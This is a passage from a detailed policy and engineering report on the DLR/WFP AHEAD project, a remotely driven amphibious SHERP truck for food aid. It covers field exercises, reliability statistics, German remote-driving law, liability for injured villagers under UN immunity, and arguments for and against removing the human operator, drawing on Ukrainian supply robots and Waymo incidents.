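The UN followed the same reasoning in Gaza, where it ran hundreds of distribution points and often used coupons to tell families when to collect their food, so that no single place drew a large crowd. OPB reported that the UN's sites were rarely as unruly as the hubs of the Gaza Humanitarian Foundation, a private body backed by the United States and Israel. Even with remote driving, a coupon system for AHEAD would need staff or a village committee to register households and settle complaints, and somebody would have to bring food to people who cannot walk to the truck.

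Villagers may also interpret the empty cab in different ways. Some might be grateful that the food came, and children will want to touch the truck. Others could conclude that WFP considers them too dangerous to visit, or that taking the cargo harms nobody. The German demonstrations involved only people who knew what the vehicle was, so they do not show how villagers would react. WFP could gauge reactions cheaply by first bringing the truck with a driver on board, showing community leaders the control container, and letting people talk to the operator over the loudspeaker. If villagers object, a SHERP with a driver on board or a boat may be the better choice, even where the remote system works.

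The truck should be unable to move during the handover. Before anyone approaches, the operator stops it on level ground, sets the parking brake and switches off the engine. A member of the village committee then turns a key at the back of the truck to disconnect the drive, so that no command from the container or software error can start the wheels while people are lifting sacks. DLR has not described such a key, but factories use similar locks on machines that workers must reach into.

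When the truck is empty, the committee member moves everyone behind a rope, walks round the truck, looks underneath and turns the key back. The operator checks the cameras, sounds the horn once and drives off at walking pace.

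## Showing that the system is ready, and settling who is responsible

AHEAD's truck, a SHERP, has never made a delivery outside an exercise. It took part in three exercises in Germany between 2022 and 2026, and its first field trial is due in Uganda in 2028. Before it drives among people who have not agreed to take part in an experiment, DLR and WFP need evidence that it rarely fails and a way to compensate anyone it hurts.

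### Three exercises in Germany

On 9 November 2022, the partners staged a small-scale delivery at Oberpfaffenhofen. Staff loaded the SHERP at a starting point, the global control centre planned the trip, and an operator in the local centre drove the truck across the site. DLR describes this as the first time the partners tested all the components together, after two years of research. The exercise showed that the local centre could receive a plan and that an operator could drive the truck from there. The truck did not enter water, and DLR still listed an emergency stop after a lost link as a future need.

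The exercise at Nordheim am Main on 25 June 2024 was much harder. The army training ground there has dense undergrowth and a lake with steep banks. The truck had to bring food to a cut-off village and help the Bavarian Red Cross evacuate people from an area hit by flooding and landslides. It crossed water under remote control for the first time. The global centre's staff worked on the same site but could not see the exercise, so they had to rely on their maps and data, as they would in a real mission.

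The operator was only about 500 metres away, and DLR's *On the road to help* mentions researchers on board to monitor the truck. That was a sensible precaution, but it is unclear how the truck would have performed with nobody on board. DLR does not report whether the researchers could stop the truck or ever had to.

In June 2026 the SHERP appeared at the closing demonstration of RESITEK, a DLR project that combines information from many sources for disaster relief. The demonstration took place at Altenahr, in a valley that floods devastated in 2021. According to Drones' *Uncrewed systems for managing disaster situations*, a trade magazine article, the truck's job was reconnaissance after extreme rainfall. DLR's *Exercise* (2026) gives the venue as a former football ground and mentions the SHERP only in a photo caption. Neither account describes a delivery or a water crossing, or explains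 who was steering. The demonstration may have shown that the truck's data are useful to emergency services, but it adds little to the evidence from Nordheim about delivering food.

DLR's public accounts of these exercises do not include the operator's takeovers, the number of failures or the distance driven. After the Nordheim exercise, DLR said the team would analyse the data it had collected.

### A schedule that slipped by four years

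In July 2023, Kowatsch told reporters that WFP would test the trucks without drivers early the next year and that South Sudan would probably get them first, according to Dawn. The first field trial is now four years later than planned and in a different country.

Neither organisation has given a reason for the delay. Funding may be part of it, since the WFP Innovation Accelerator credits new Bavarian funding in 2025 with making the current phase of testing possible. Uganda may also be an easier place to begin, because WFP's drivers already use SHERPs there and the project can compare remote driving with ordinary driving in the same country. The delay is a good reason not to treat the 2028 target as a promise, but it does not show that the technology has failed.

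### What Ukraine's supply robots show

Ukraine's army has the closest thing to a long record of remotely controlled deliveries in dangerous places. Its ground robots carry ammunition, water and food to the front line and bring wounded soldiers back. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 9 000 frontline missions in March* (2026) reports just over 2,900 missions for November 2025. The ministry's *Robots at work* (2026) lists 7,511 for January 2026 and 25,143 for August. Farrell's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026) gives 31,398 for October.

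Remote supply has become routine work for ordinary soldiers. The number of units using the robots rose from 67 to 167 in the four months to March 2026.

The mission counts do not show how often the robots fail, because they leave out failed trips. Farrell explains that units log each successful mission and earn points for it, which they can spend on equipment. This gives units an incentive to report as many successes as they can. An officer quoted in the Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive* said that in some conditions, Russian drones and rough ground stop the robots from reaching their destination four times out of five.

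Figures for losses are also uncertain. The mission counts leave out the robots Ukraine loses, and Ukraine's claims about Russian losses conflict. Ukraine says it hit more than 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026, but Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*, notes that the General Staff's own count since 2022 is only 3,213.

The causes of failure are clearer. A Ukrainian soldier told Small Wars Journal (2025) that small attack drones were the main threat, and units avoided driving in daylight because of them. War on the Rocks adds mines, gunfire, broken communications and difficult terrain. AHEAD would face broken communications and difficult terrain even in a country at peace. According to Euromaidan Press' *Problem with Ukraine's 25,000 combat robots isn't hardware*, Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, considers stable communications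 the critical constraint. A commander in the same outlet's *"Future of war" meets Ukraine's black soil* describes wheels clogged with mud, failing electronics and unreliable first missions.

Such trips can be slow. In March 2026, a robot near Pokrovsk took 12 hours to fetch a wounded soldier, travelling about 12 km each way at roughly two kilometres an hour. An attack drone hit the robot, and it briefly lost its link, but the soldier survived.

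A lost link can also put people back into the danger a robot was meant to spare them. The Modern War Institute's *Networked for War* describes a bomb-disposal team whose robot's most common failure was losing contact, especially behind buildings and ditches. The team leader then had to walk up and disarm the bomb by hand. With AHEAD, the equivalent risk falls on a mechanic who has to walk to a stranded truck.

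The comparison has limits. Ukraine's robots carry only 200 to 300 kg, according to the ministry's *Machines instead of people* (2026), so they would need 50 to 75 missions to deliver the 15 tonnes in the earlier example. An army at war can also accept losing many robots as long as soldiers survive. Ukraine's mission counts don't measure harm to bystanders, which WFP most needs to know about.

### When research equipment stays behind

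After a fire at a German chemical plant in November 2024, explosive gas remained in a damaged reactor, and a team sent in a remotely controlled robot to open a valve. Lichtenfeld, Bark and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from the Field*, report that the mission succeeded, but without the research equipment they had built for the robot. The laser scanner, heat cameras and assistance software needed Wi-Fi, which the team could not set up over 200 metres in the time available. The equipment was also not sealed against water and corrosive fumes.

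The operators therefore drove with the manufacturer's three cameras and basic radio. Without software to warn of obstacles or tipping, they had to drive extremely cautiously and took about ten minutes to cover a short distance. A plant employee beside them helped them identify the right reactor on the screen.

AHEAD's assistance software comes from research projects, and mud, heat and weak radio links could stop it working, so operators should practise driving the truck without it. The Uganda trial should use the equipment WFP intends to deploy, because results from a carefully maintained prototype may not apply to that equipment.

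### How far the truck must drive to prove itself

Suppose DLR wants to show that serious failures happen less than once in 10,000 km. A serious failure here means that the truck injures someone, or moves in a way that could easily have done so. If such failures occur at random at an average rate of r per kilometre, the chance of driving n kilometres without one is:

P(no failure) = e^(−r × n)

After n kilometres without a failure, engineers can work out the highest rate that is still reasonably plausible. The usual choice is the rate at which so long a clean run would have had only a five percent chance:

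e^(−r × n) = 0.05, so r = 3.0 ÷ n

If a system drives n km without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n per km. A bound of one failure in 10,000 km therefore requires 30,000 km without a failure, or 1,500 trips of 20 km. A SHERP making two round trips a day on a 20 km leg would need 375 days to cover that distance.

| Distance without a serious failure | Highest plausible rate | What this would mean on a 20 km trip |
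|---|---|---|
| 10 km | 1 in 3.3 km | 6 failures per trip |
| 600 km | 1 in 200 km | 1 failure in 10 trips |
| 3,000 km | 1 in 1,000 km | 1 failure in 50 trips |
| 30,000 km | 1 in 10,000 km | 1 failure in 500 trips |

A successful demonstration over a few kilometres therefore proves very little about reliability. Even completing the whole 15-tonne delivery, which covers 600 km, without a serious failure could not rule out an average of one such failure every ten trips. If one failure occurs during the trial, the distance needed for the same bound rises from 30,000 km to about 47,000 km.

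A target of one serious failure in 10,000 km would allow about one for every 17 deliveries of this size, which is not especially strict. That rate might be tolerable for failures that leave a truck stuck and needing rescue, but not for failures that injure people. DLR and WFP should set a separate limit for each kind of failure before the trial begins.

The calculation also assumes that the ground and the truck stay the same. Thirty thousand kilometres on dry tracks would not test river crossings, and a major software update could introduce new faults. A single trial in Uganda is very unlikely to cover the distance needed. The partners can learn more from fewer kilometres by repeatedly staging the dangerous moments, because the same rule applies to events as well as distance. For example, 300 staged radio failures without a wrong response would put the error rate below about one in 100.

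### What to measure in Uganda

The tests in this table are inferences from the failures described so far, and not a published DLR or WFP plan.

| Test | How to carry it out | What a clean result would support |
|---|---|---|
| Lost link on land | Cut the radio 300 times without warning the operator, at different speeds and on different slopes | Fewer than 1 wrong response in 100 |
| Lost link in water | Cut it 60 times in different currents, with a rescue boat nearby | Fewer than 1 wrong response in 20 |
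| People near the truck | Place dummies lying, sitting and half hidden in local grass, 300 times | The truck misses fewer than 1 in 100 |
| Operator takeovers | Log the place, reason and driving mode each time | A realistic crew size, and knowledge of where software can drive |
| Recoveries | Count the people who go to a stuck truck and the time they spend in danger | Whether remote driving reduces total exposure |
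| Comparison with a driver | Send a SHERP with a driver along the same route on alternate days | Whether remote driving is better or worse on that route |

The comparison with a driver matters most, and WFP can begin it now. Its SHERP drivers know how often the trucks get stuck, tip over or hit something. If WFP records these events per kilometre until 2028, the project will have a baseline for judging whether ten stuck trucks in a season is a good result or a poor one.

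The trial should begin with a monitor on board who can stop the truck. Next, the monitor should follow at a distance with a separate stop control. The truck should travel alone only after both stages. The team should count every accident the monitor prevents as a failure, because the truck will later travel without a monitor. Ordinary deliveries should continue during the trial so that no village depends on an experimental truck for its food.

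Someone outside the project should check the results and decide whether the truck may move to the next stage. DLR's engineers have spent years building it and WFP's innovation staff have promoted it in public, so both groups have reason to want it to succeed.

### What German law requires of a remote driver

Germany has one of the more detailed sets of rules for remote driving. Until late 2025, remote driving on public roads was possible only in individually authorised tests, according to *Research Needs in Teleoperation* (2025), a report from BASt, the federal road research institute. An ordinance that took effect on 1 December 2025 now permits it for a five-year trial period (Bundesgesetzblatt, *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge*, 2025).

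The ordinance applies only to public roads in Germany, and the operator must be in Germany too. It has no force on a track in Uganda, but it is still a useful checklist for WFP because German officials had to settle many of the same questions.

| Subject | German requirement | What it would mean for AHEAD |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Aged at least 21, with three years' driving experience in the vehicle class and special training; drives one vehicle at a time | Easy to adopt |
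| Employer | The vehicle's keeper, the person or body responsible for it, must employ the operator | WFP could not hire a contractor to drive its truck |
| Alertness | A breath test before work, and a system that checks whether the operator is present and attentive | Would help with a bored operator |
| Control station | It must not move during the drive, and must play sound that the operator cannot switch off | The container stands still, but DLR's accounts do not mention sound |
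| Delay | At most 0.2 seconds for video and command together, or the vehicle must slow down | Hard to meet over a satellite link |
| Lost link | The vehicle detects it and brings itself to a standstill in the safest possible place | Suits firm ground but not a river |
| Insurance | Liability cover must include the operator | WFP would need a policy written for a truck with an empty cab |

The ordinance's delay limit is less strict than it looks because it covers only the time until the command reaches the steering motor. The car in Luxembourg had a total delay of about half a second, but only roughly 0.23 seconds of that would count. A geostationary satellite link would add 0.48 seconds and exceed the limit by itself.

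When the delay is too long, the control station must calculate a lower speed:

new speed = current speed × 0.2 ÷ delay in seconds

At 10 km/h and a delay of 0.25 seconds, the new speed is 8 km/h. If the delay persists, the station has to repeat the calculation from the lower speed, which gives 6.4 km/h and then 5.1 km/h. Read literally, the rule would slow a truck with a permanently slow link almost to a standstill. That is reasonable for a road vehicle with a temporary network problem, but AHEAD would need a fixed speed limit for each delay instead.

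The rule for lost links suits an amphibious truck even less, because the only safe state it defines is a standstill. A rule for AHEAD would need a separate safe state for river crossings.

The ordinance treats the remote operator as the driver. Bird & Bird's *Germany*, a law firm's commentary, notes that this makes a driver's ordinary duties hard to carry out, because a person in a control centre cannot put out a warning triangle, secure a load or wait at the scene of an accident. The firm also expects further debate about who is liable for technical failures. An AHEAD operator whose truck hits someone 20 km away cannot give first aid either, so before each trip the team would need to arrange for a trained person and a way to reach a clinic.

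Fire brigades, the army and civil protection units are exempt from the ordinary rules where their official duties require it. The exemption might cover a remotely driven SHERP in a German flood, depending on who runs the operation. Driving it under the exemption would not show that the truck meets the ordinary rules.

### Which law applies in Uganda

A trial in Uganda would fall under Ugandan law, so WFP would need the government's permission for the vehicle, the radio frequencies and the drone, and would have to agree with it on who may see the video. If Uganda has no rules for a truck without a driver on board, WFP and the government can write the conditions into an agreement for the trial. They should also settle whether the operator counts as the driver. A route that crosses a border would need the same agreement with both governments.

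An organisation can be bound by a law without having to answer in court for breaking it. Under the 1946 Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations, no court can hear a case against the UN unless the UN waives its immunity. WFP relies on this immunity as a UN programme, because a hostile government or a local court could otherwise seize food and vehicles or block an operation. UN staff also have immunity for their official work, but the Secretary-General can waive it and must do so when it would obstruct justice without serving the UN's interests.

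This protection does not automatically cover everyone working on AHEAD. A DLR engineer driving the truck during the trial, or a contractor driving it later, may have no immunity unless the agreement with the host government provides it. Operators should know before the first trip who will pay for a lawyer if they need one.

### How an injured villager could get compensation

Suppose the truck rolls back during unloading and crushes a woman's foot. She needs an operation and cannot farm for a season. In Germany, the vehicle's keeper would usually have to compensate her even if nobody had made a mistake, and the keeper's insurer would pay. In a Ugandan village, she could seek compensation in several ways, but none would be certain to succeed.

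The simplest option is a claim to WFP. UN bodies normally insure their vehicles against injuries to other people, and most ordinary road accidents end in a settlement. But an insurer may argue that a policy written for trucks with drivers does not cover an experimental truck with an empty cab.

If WFP rejects her claim, she cannot simply sue. The 1946 convention obliges the UN to provide some way of settling private disputes, but it does not give her a court that can enforce this. For example, after UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti in 2010, thousands of victims asked for compensation. The UN declared the claims "not receivable" in 2013, and an American appeals court upheld its immunity in 2016. A crushed foot is a much more ordinary claim, so WFP would probably settle it, but it could choose not to.

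She could also turn to her own government. UN agreements with host countries often make the government responsible for third-party claims, except in cases of gross negligence or deliberate wrongdoing. That helps her only if the government has the money and an office that handles such claims.

In Germany, a villager could in principle sue DLR or a company that made a faulty part, because they do not share the UN's immunity. She would need a German lawyer and evidence of the fault, and the court would often have to apply Ugandan law. Few villagers could afford this without help.

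Whichever legal route a claimant takes, evidence is a problem. The truck may have rolled because the operator forgot the brake, a command arrived late, the software released the brake or a worn part failed. The records that could settle this would belong to WFP or DLR, not the claimant. The German ordinance addresses the same problem by requiring the vehicle's keeper to store data from ten seconds before a crash to ten seconds after it, and to give them to anyone who needs them for a legal claim. WFP could accept this duty voluntarily.

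The following arrangement would be fairer. It is a suggestion, and neither WFP nor DLR has announced anything like it:

1. WFP agrees in writing to pay for injuries caused by the truck, whoever was at fault, and recovers the money from DLR, suppliers or insurers afterwards.
2. The truck carries a telephone number in the local languages. (German law already requires an emergency number on the side window of a remotely driven vehicle.) The village contact helps people who cannot read or have no phone.
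3. WFP pays for urgent medical care at once, without asking the injured person to give up any further claim.
4. The team saves all video and driving data after an injury and gives a copy to an independent investigator.
5. If the injured person and WFP cannot agree, an arbitrator whom both accept makes a binding decision, and WFP pays the costs.

WFP should explain these terms to the village before the first trip, at the meeting where it introduces the truck. The truck should not travel alone until the insurer has confirmed the cover in writing.

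## Arguments for and against removing the operator

AHEAD's partners plan to keep a person in charge of the truck. Armin Wedler said in July 2026 that full autonomy would be possible, but "we have to have a human in the loop". Geo News reports that he cited the lack of streets and the danger of the truck being swarmed, then said, "There's no AI autonomous algorithms ever capable to handle that safely."

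Wedler's "ever" may mean that no algorithm has managed this so far, or that none will. If he meant the first, WFP could one day remove the operator. He also said that the team could not process everything without AI, so he does not object to AI as such.

### Three claims to keep apart

People who quote the remark could be making any of three claims, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | What would support it | What would refute it |
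|---|---|---|
| Today's software is not safe enough around a swarmed truck | Trials in which it makes more dangerous mistakes than a remote operator facing the same staged crowds | Trials in which it makes no more than the operator does, and few enough to be acceptable |
| Nobody can yet show that it is safe enough | A record too short to rule out serious failures | A long enough record, checked by someone outside the project |
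| No software will ever be safe enough | A reason why the task needs something that software cannot have | One system that does the task safely |

The easiest claim to defend is that nobody can yet show that the trucks would be safe without an operator. AHEAD has made no real deliveries, and the off-road trials elsewhere took place away from crowds. But nobody has tested a remote operator among crowds either, so this lack of evidence is a reason for caution about the whole system and does not by itself favour a person over software.

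How safe today's software is compared with an operator depends on the task. When people surround the truck, the safe response is to stop and stay stopped, and software can brake sooner than a person. Moving off again is much harder, because someone may be under the truck. No published trial compares software with a remote operator at this task, so the claim that software is less safe at it is plausible but untested.

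### Search robots with and without an operator

A set of search missions in Australia is the closest thing to a direct comparison. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2022) covers 16 missions based on a DARPA contest in which robots search tunnels and caves for objects such as ropes, drills and dummies representing survivors. Four were earlier cave runs that the researchers analysed afterwards, and the other twelve were the actual test. An operator could redirect or steer the robots in six of the twelve, and the robots explored by themselves in the other six. Three or four robots had 30 minutes to find 16 objects on a course with ramps, loose ground and dead ends.

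| Result over six missions | With an operator | Robots alone |
|---|---|---|
| Objects found, out of 96 | 90 | 81 |
| Ground covered | 17,714 m² | 15,937 m² |
| Average time to the first find | 2 min 24 s | 3 min 2 s |
| Average wait before the operator looked at a find | 1 min 43 s | 1 min 8 s |
| Safety-related events | 2 | 3 |

(The results of the individual missions add up to 79 for the robots alone. The total of 81 seems to include two objects that came in after time had run out.)

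Seven of the nine extra objects came from a single pair of missions, in which a new obstacle had narrowed a passage. The robots on their own got stuck there and found seven objects. In the other mission, an operator got the robots past the obstacle and the team found 14. In the other five pairs, the teams with an operator found 76 objects and the robots alone found 74. The operators steered directly for only about two minutes per mission. An aid truck's operator might be useful in the same way, doing little for most of the trip and getting the truck through one difficult place.

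Having an operator did not make the robots safe, as one fell into a ditch during a mission with an operator. The difference between two events and three is too small to mean anything. One operator recalled that taking over from the software during an earlier cave run had made robots roll over and damaged them. After watching the robots work alone, the operators said they would intervene less in future.

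The experiment also had only two operators, each of whom had done about 100 runs. Even in the autonomous missions, a person confirmed every find, and people with stop buttons followed the robots on an otherwise empty course. The results therefore support having a person available to help a stuck robot, but they are not evidence about operating around crowds.

### Robotaxi safety figures

There are far more data on robotaxis. By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles (437 million km) with no driver on board. Waymo calculates that they had 95 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities, or about three instead of 58. They had seven crashes that injured a pedestrian, compared with an estimated 93 for human drivers. Waymo publishes these figures itself, but it takes its own crashes from reports that it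 must file with the US government. The figures are strong evidence that software can drive safely near people on city streets.

The evidence from driverless cars is much less relevant to an aid truck. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars travel only on urban roads that the company has already mapped. They are compared with ordinary drivers, some of them drunk, tired or speeding, whereas a driverless AHEAD truck would replace a trained operator who drives at walking or cycling pace. Pedestrians near the cars are also mostly trying to stay out of their way.

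In April 2026, an empty Waymo car detected floodwater that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles and, as an interim remedy, stopped its cars from driving at times and in places where faster roads had a raised risk of flooding. AHEAD cannot use that remedy because its truck is meant for flooded ground.

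Waymo's cars have also had trouble where people close lanes or direct traffic. Digital Journal's *Waymo pulls self-driving cars from US freeways after California ban* (2026) reports that the company withdrew its cars from freeways across the country in November 2026, after California banned them from its own. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, describes at least eight incidents involving closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo updated its software on 6 November, but a few days later three more cars drove into lanes that workers had closed with cones. One car tried to pass a rolling police roadblock, according to Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*. A recall that month also covered junctions where a person directs the traffic, and an aid truck would depend on the same kind of gestures at every checkpoint.

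AHEAD could not drive far enough to build a record comparable to Waymo's. Fifty SHERPs, each driving 80 km a day, would need about 300 years to cover the same distance. WFP would have to rely on staged tests and simulation instead, which makes safety harder to show even if the software is good.

### Remote help and the San Francisco power cut

Robotaxis are also not fully autonomous in the sense used here, because they can ask a person for help. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote assistants on duty for a fleet of 3,000 cars. The assistants do not watch any car continuously, and the software can reject their advice. With the whole fleet on the road, each car could get at most 1.4 minutes of a person's attention per hour on average (70 × 60 ÷ 3,000).

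*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, says that seven self-driving vehicle companies, including Waymo and Tesla, refused to disclose how often remote staff help their vehicles. Markey is a critic of the industry, but without that information outsiders cannot tell how much of the safety record depends on people. Tesla did say that its staff can take over a car and drive it remotely at up to 10 mph (16 km/h).

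On 20 December 2025, Waymo had too few people to handle the help requests from its cars. A fire at a substation cut power to about 30 percent of San Francisco and put traffic lights out. More than 1,500 robotaxis stalled at junctions or in traffic lanes, according to *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, the San Francisco County Transportation Authority's account of a hearing on the incident. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, and stalled cars delayed one ambulance for 40 minutes.

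Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes asks a person to confirm that it is safe to go. The company's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) confirms that a spike in these requests created a backlog and delayed the replies, although the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The Voice of San Francisco adds that the cars managed at first but that the requests overloaded the system as evening came.

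If 1,500 cars sent requests at once and each answer took 30 seconds, 70 assistants would need almost 11 minutes to clear the backlog. The 30 seconds is an assumption, and the real requests arrived over several hours. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that emergency services made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline and in at least one case waited on hold for 53 minutes. Some stalled robotaxis also blocked others. Stanford CIS points out that staff may then need to move particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car separately.

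Supporters of removing operators could argue that Waymo's cars waited for permission they didn't need, while opponents could reply that the software asked because it was unsure. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the software did not appear to have failed and called the event an "operational management failure". Waymo has since updated the cars to cross junctions more decisively where the traffic lights are out. It also says it has improved its staffing for major incidents, though KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* reports that its representatives could not say how many people it had added.

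### Reasons to keep the operator

The most common argument for keeping an operator is that engineers can't prepare for every rare event. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that robotaxis keep running into unexpected situations as they spread to more US cities, now 15. An aid truck would meet more of them on an unmapped, flooded plain with armed groups. After a robotaxi hit a child in Santa Monica, a remote assistant called the emergency number and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The child had minor injuries.

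An operator may also be meeting a rare event for the first time, with delayed video and a few seconds to react, whereas engineers can test software on thousands of recorded accidents before it drives. In the Santa Monica example, the software braked and the assistant helped afterwards. This supports having somebody who can respond quickly more than it supports having someone steer the whole way.

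Some decisions are moral as well as technical. People from another village might stop the truck and ask for half the load, or a family might lay a wounded man in the cargo space and ask for him to be taken to a clinic. Software could follow rules that the logistics officer wrote beforehand, and in many cases that would be enough. But no officer can foresee every request, and a recorded refusal would be a poor answer to the family. These decisions can usually wait a few minutes while the truck stands still, so someone who is not a driver could make them by phone.

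Keeping a person in charge also means that someone can be held responsible. The UN system's principles on the ethical use of AI, which the heads of its organisations endorsed in 2022, apply to WFP. They require human oversight, including the ability to override a system, and under them UN organisations should not as a rule leave life-and-death decisions to AI. The International Committee of the Red Cross has also argued for human control over tasks that could have serious consequences for people's lives. A self-driving truck would be hard to reconcile with either position if nobody could stop or contact it, but not if someone supervised it and had a stop button.

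Supporters of removing the operator reply that an organisation can take responsibility without putting a person at the controls. A written promise from WFP to pay for injuries would do more to compensate an injured villager than the name of an operator 20 km away, but it does not replace the operator's power to stop the truck before it hurts anyone.

The argument about trust has the least evidence. *Robot-Assisted Nuclear Disaster Response* (2022), a report on a field exercise, says that emergency organisations are often sceptical of autonomous systems, and recommends adding autonomy gradually while keeping a person in the loop. This describes the views of professionals who use robots. Villagers waiting for food would never see the operator, so they may care more about the local contact and whether the food arrives. Neither WFP nor DLR has published a survey on this, but WFP could ask the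 communities it already serves using SHERPs with drivers on board.

### Reasons to remove the operator

A truck that depends on a radio link can be stranded when a hill or a jammer blocks the signal, whereas a fully autonomous truck could keep driving. The counterargument is that short gaps in the signal require much less than full autonomy, because an operator can approve a stretch of ground in advance. Longer gaps strengthen the case for full autonomy, but they also increase the risk that the truck will meet something nobody foresaw.

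Operators also get tired and make mistakes. In the nuclear exercise, performance worsened mainly because of the demands on the operator's thinking and attention. Robinson and colleagues cite earlier research in which operators contributed to more than half of robot failures. Removing the operator would eliminate those errors, but the software would then have to recover from its own errors alone. Giving the operator less to do is a safer first step, as long as the work does not become so dull that attention drifts.

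Cost is a serious objection to one operator per truck. With the crew of four suggested for a full working day, 50 SHERPs would need 200 people. Full autonomy would remove the need for the two drivers in each crew, or 100 people in total, but the technicians and probably the drone pilots would stay. The saving would matter to WFP, but moving food in trucks that carry only one or two tonnes would still be expensive.

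Removing the operator could also reduce the danger to the crew, since the site of the local control centre can become unsafe overnight. A fully autonomous truck would not need drivers there, but an operator could also work from much further away if the link allowed it. Waymo's assistants abroad work with a median one-way delay of 250 milliseconds, which is fine for giving advice but would force a remote driver to go slowly. Under either arrangement, people would still have to be on site to load and repair the truck.

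The strongest moral argument for removing the operator is that requiring one can stop food from reaching people who have none. Suppose a village has run out of food. The river is closed, aircraft cannot fly, the route is too dangerous for a driver, and a jammer blocks the radio link along ten kilometres of it. A firm rule that a person must always be in the loop would leave 1,000 people hungry to avoid a risk that might be small.

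In that case, letting the truck cross the gap alone would be reasonable if a drone had just found the ground empty and WFP had accepted that it might lose the truck. The truck could then stop a kilometre short of the village, where the village contact would meet it and keep people away until the operator had a working link again. If no link were possible there either, a person beside the truck with a stop control would be a better substitute than software alone. Hunger can therefore justify driving without an operator for part of a journey, but it is a much weaker reason for having nobody supervise the truck when it arrives.

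### Whether "ever" is justified

AI is improving too quickly to safely forecast that remote driving of aid trucks will always need an operator. DARPA's trials showed that learned models can already control vehicles off the road, and the scores of models that label off-road pictures have risen sharply since 2024. The total distance Waymo's vehicles have driven without a driver on board grew by roughly 50 million miles between March and June 2026.

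None of this progress took place in a hungry crowd, and progress at one task does not guarantee it at another. But the claim that software will never cope needs more than a list of present failures. There has to be some lasting obstacle, and the obvious candidates do not hold up well:

- **Hidden people.** If no camera covers the ground behind the wheels, the operator is as blind there as the software.
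- **Intentions.** Operators also have to guess what people running towards the truck intend, and there is no known reason why software could not learn to guess as well as they do.
- **Training data.** Nobody can ethically make people desperate in order to film them. This may slow development for years. Recordings of ordinary food distributions and simulated crowds could fill part of the gap, but they would make it harder to show that the software works when people are desperate.
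- **Wanting to speak to a person.** A community may always prefer this. It is a good reason to keep somebody on the loudspeaker, but it has nothing to do with whether an algorithm can control the truck safely.

Wedler's statement is reasonable as a description of 2026, but no evidence supports it as a prediction about all future software. He leads a remote-control project, so a permanent need for operators would suit his work, though he also knows the truck's limits better than an outsider does. WFP should decide before the Uganda trial which results would allow it to reduce the operator's role and which would require more supervision. Otherwise, each side can interpret the trial as support for its existing view.

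### Blame without control

Keeping a person in the loop can also be unfair to that person, who may take the blame for a system that he or she barely controlled. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the front of a car, which crumples to protect the people inside.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an incident in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. A Waymo car stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Nobody was hurt, and five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally.

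Two days after the agency released these facts, School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) blamed the assistant in its headline, but the agency had called its information preliminary and had not yet determined the probable cause. Waymo had recalled the software of 3,067 cars a month earlier because its cars were passing school buses, so the problem was older than the assistant's answer. The wrong "No" still mattered, because the car had stopped correctly until then. The published facts do not include what the assistant could see or how long the answer took.

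The same case weakens the promise all seven companies made to Markey's office that their software would ignore dangerous advice, because in Austin the software followed such advice.

AHEAD's operator would have more control than a remote assistant, but sometimes not enough to prevent a collision. Suppose the truck is driving itself at 10 km/h and the software raises an alarm when a person is four metres ahead. With half a second of delay and one second for the operator to react, the truck travels 4.2 metres before the operator's command starts to brake it. Under a rule like the German ordinance, the operator would count as the driver despite being unable to prevent the collision.

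To reduce this unfairness, WFP should hold operators responsible only for dangers that were visible on their screens early enough to act on, and should let them stop the truck without having to justify the lost time. Trip recordings should include the picture as the operator saw it, with its delay, because the sharper picture stored on the truck would make mistakes look less excusable than they were.

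The questions AHEAD's truck sends to its operator should also be worded so that the truck stays stopped if the operator doesn't answer, is unsure or clicks carelessly. In Austin, a single "No" was enough to let the car proceed. These are suggestions, and neither DLR nor WFP has published rules on the subject.

Removing the operator would end the unfairness to that person, but it would not settle who is responsible for the truck. WFP and DLR could blame the software, the supplier or each other, unless WFP had promised in advance to pay.

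### Dividing the route between software and a person

The arguments for and against removing the operator apply to different parts of the trip. Together, they support letting software drive on dry, open ground and having a person take over at riverbanks, checkpoints and villages.

It is less clear whether the operator may look away while the software drives. A stretch that was empty in the morning's drone pictures may have a herder on it by noon, and a truck that fails to detect the herder will not alert the operator. The operator should therefore keep watching, even on stretches that looked empty, until the truck has passed the staged tests with dummies in the grass.

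| Arrangement | What it gains | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Software drives on empty ground, a person takes over at water and near people | Spares the operator hours of steering | Someone appears where the plan shows nobody |
| One operator looks after several trucks | Fewer operators | Two trucks need help at once |
| A driver leads a convoy of unoccupied trucks | More food for each driver at risk | The driver is back on the dangerous route |

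### How often two trucks need help at once

An operator who no longer has to watch one truck all the time could look after a second. Robinson and colleagues cite research suggesting that one person can manage four to eight partly autonomous robots.

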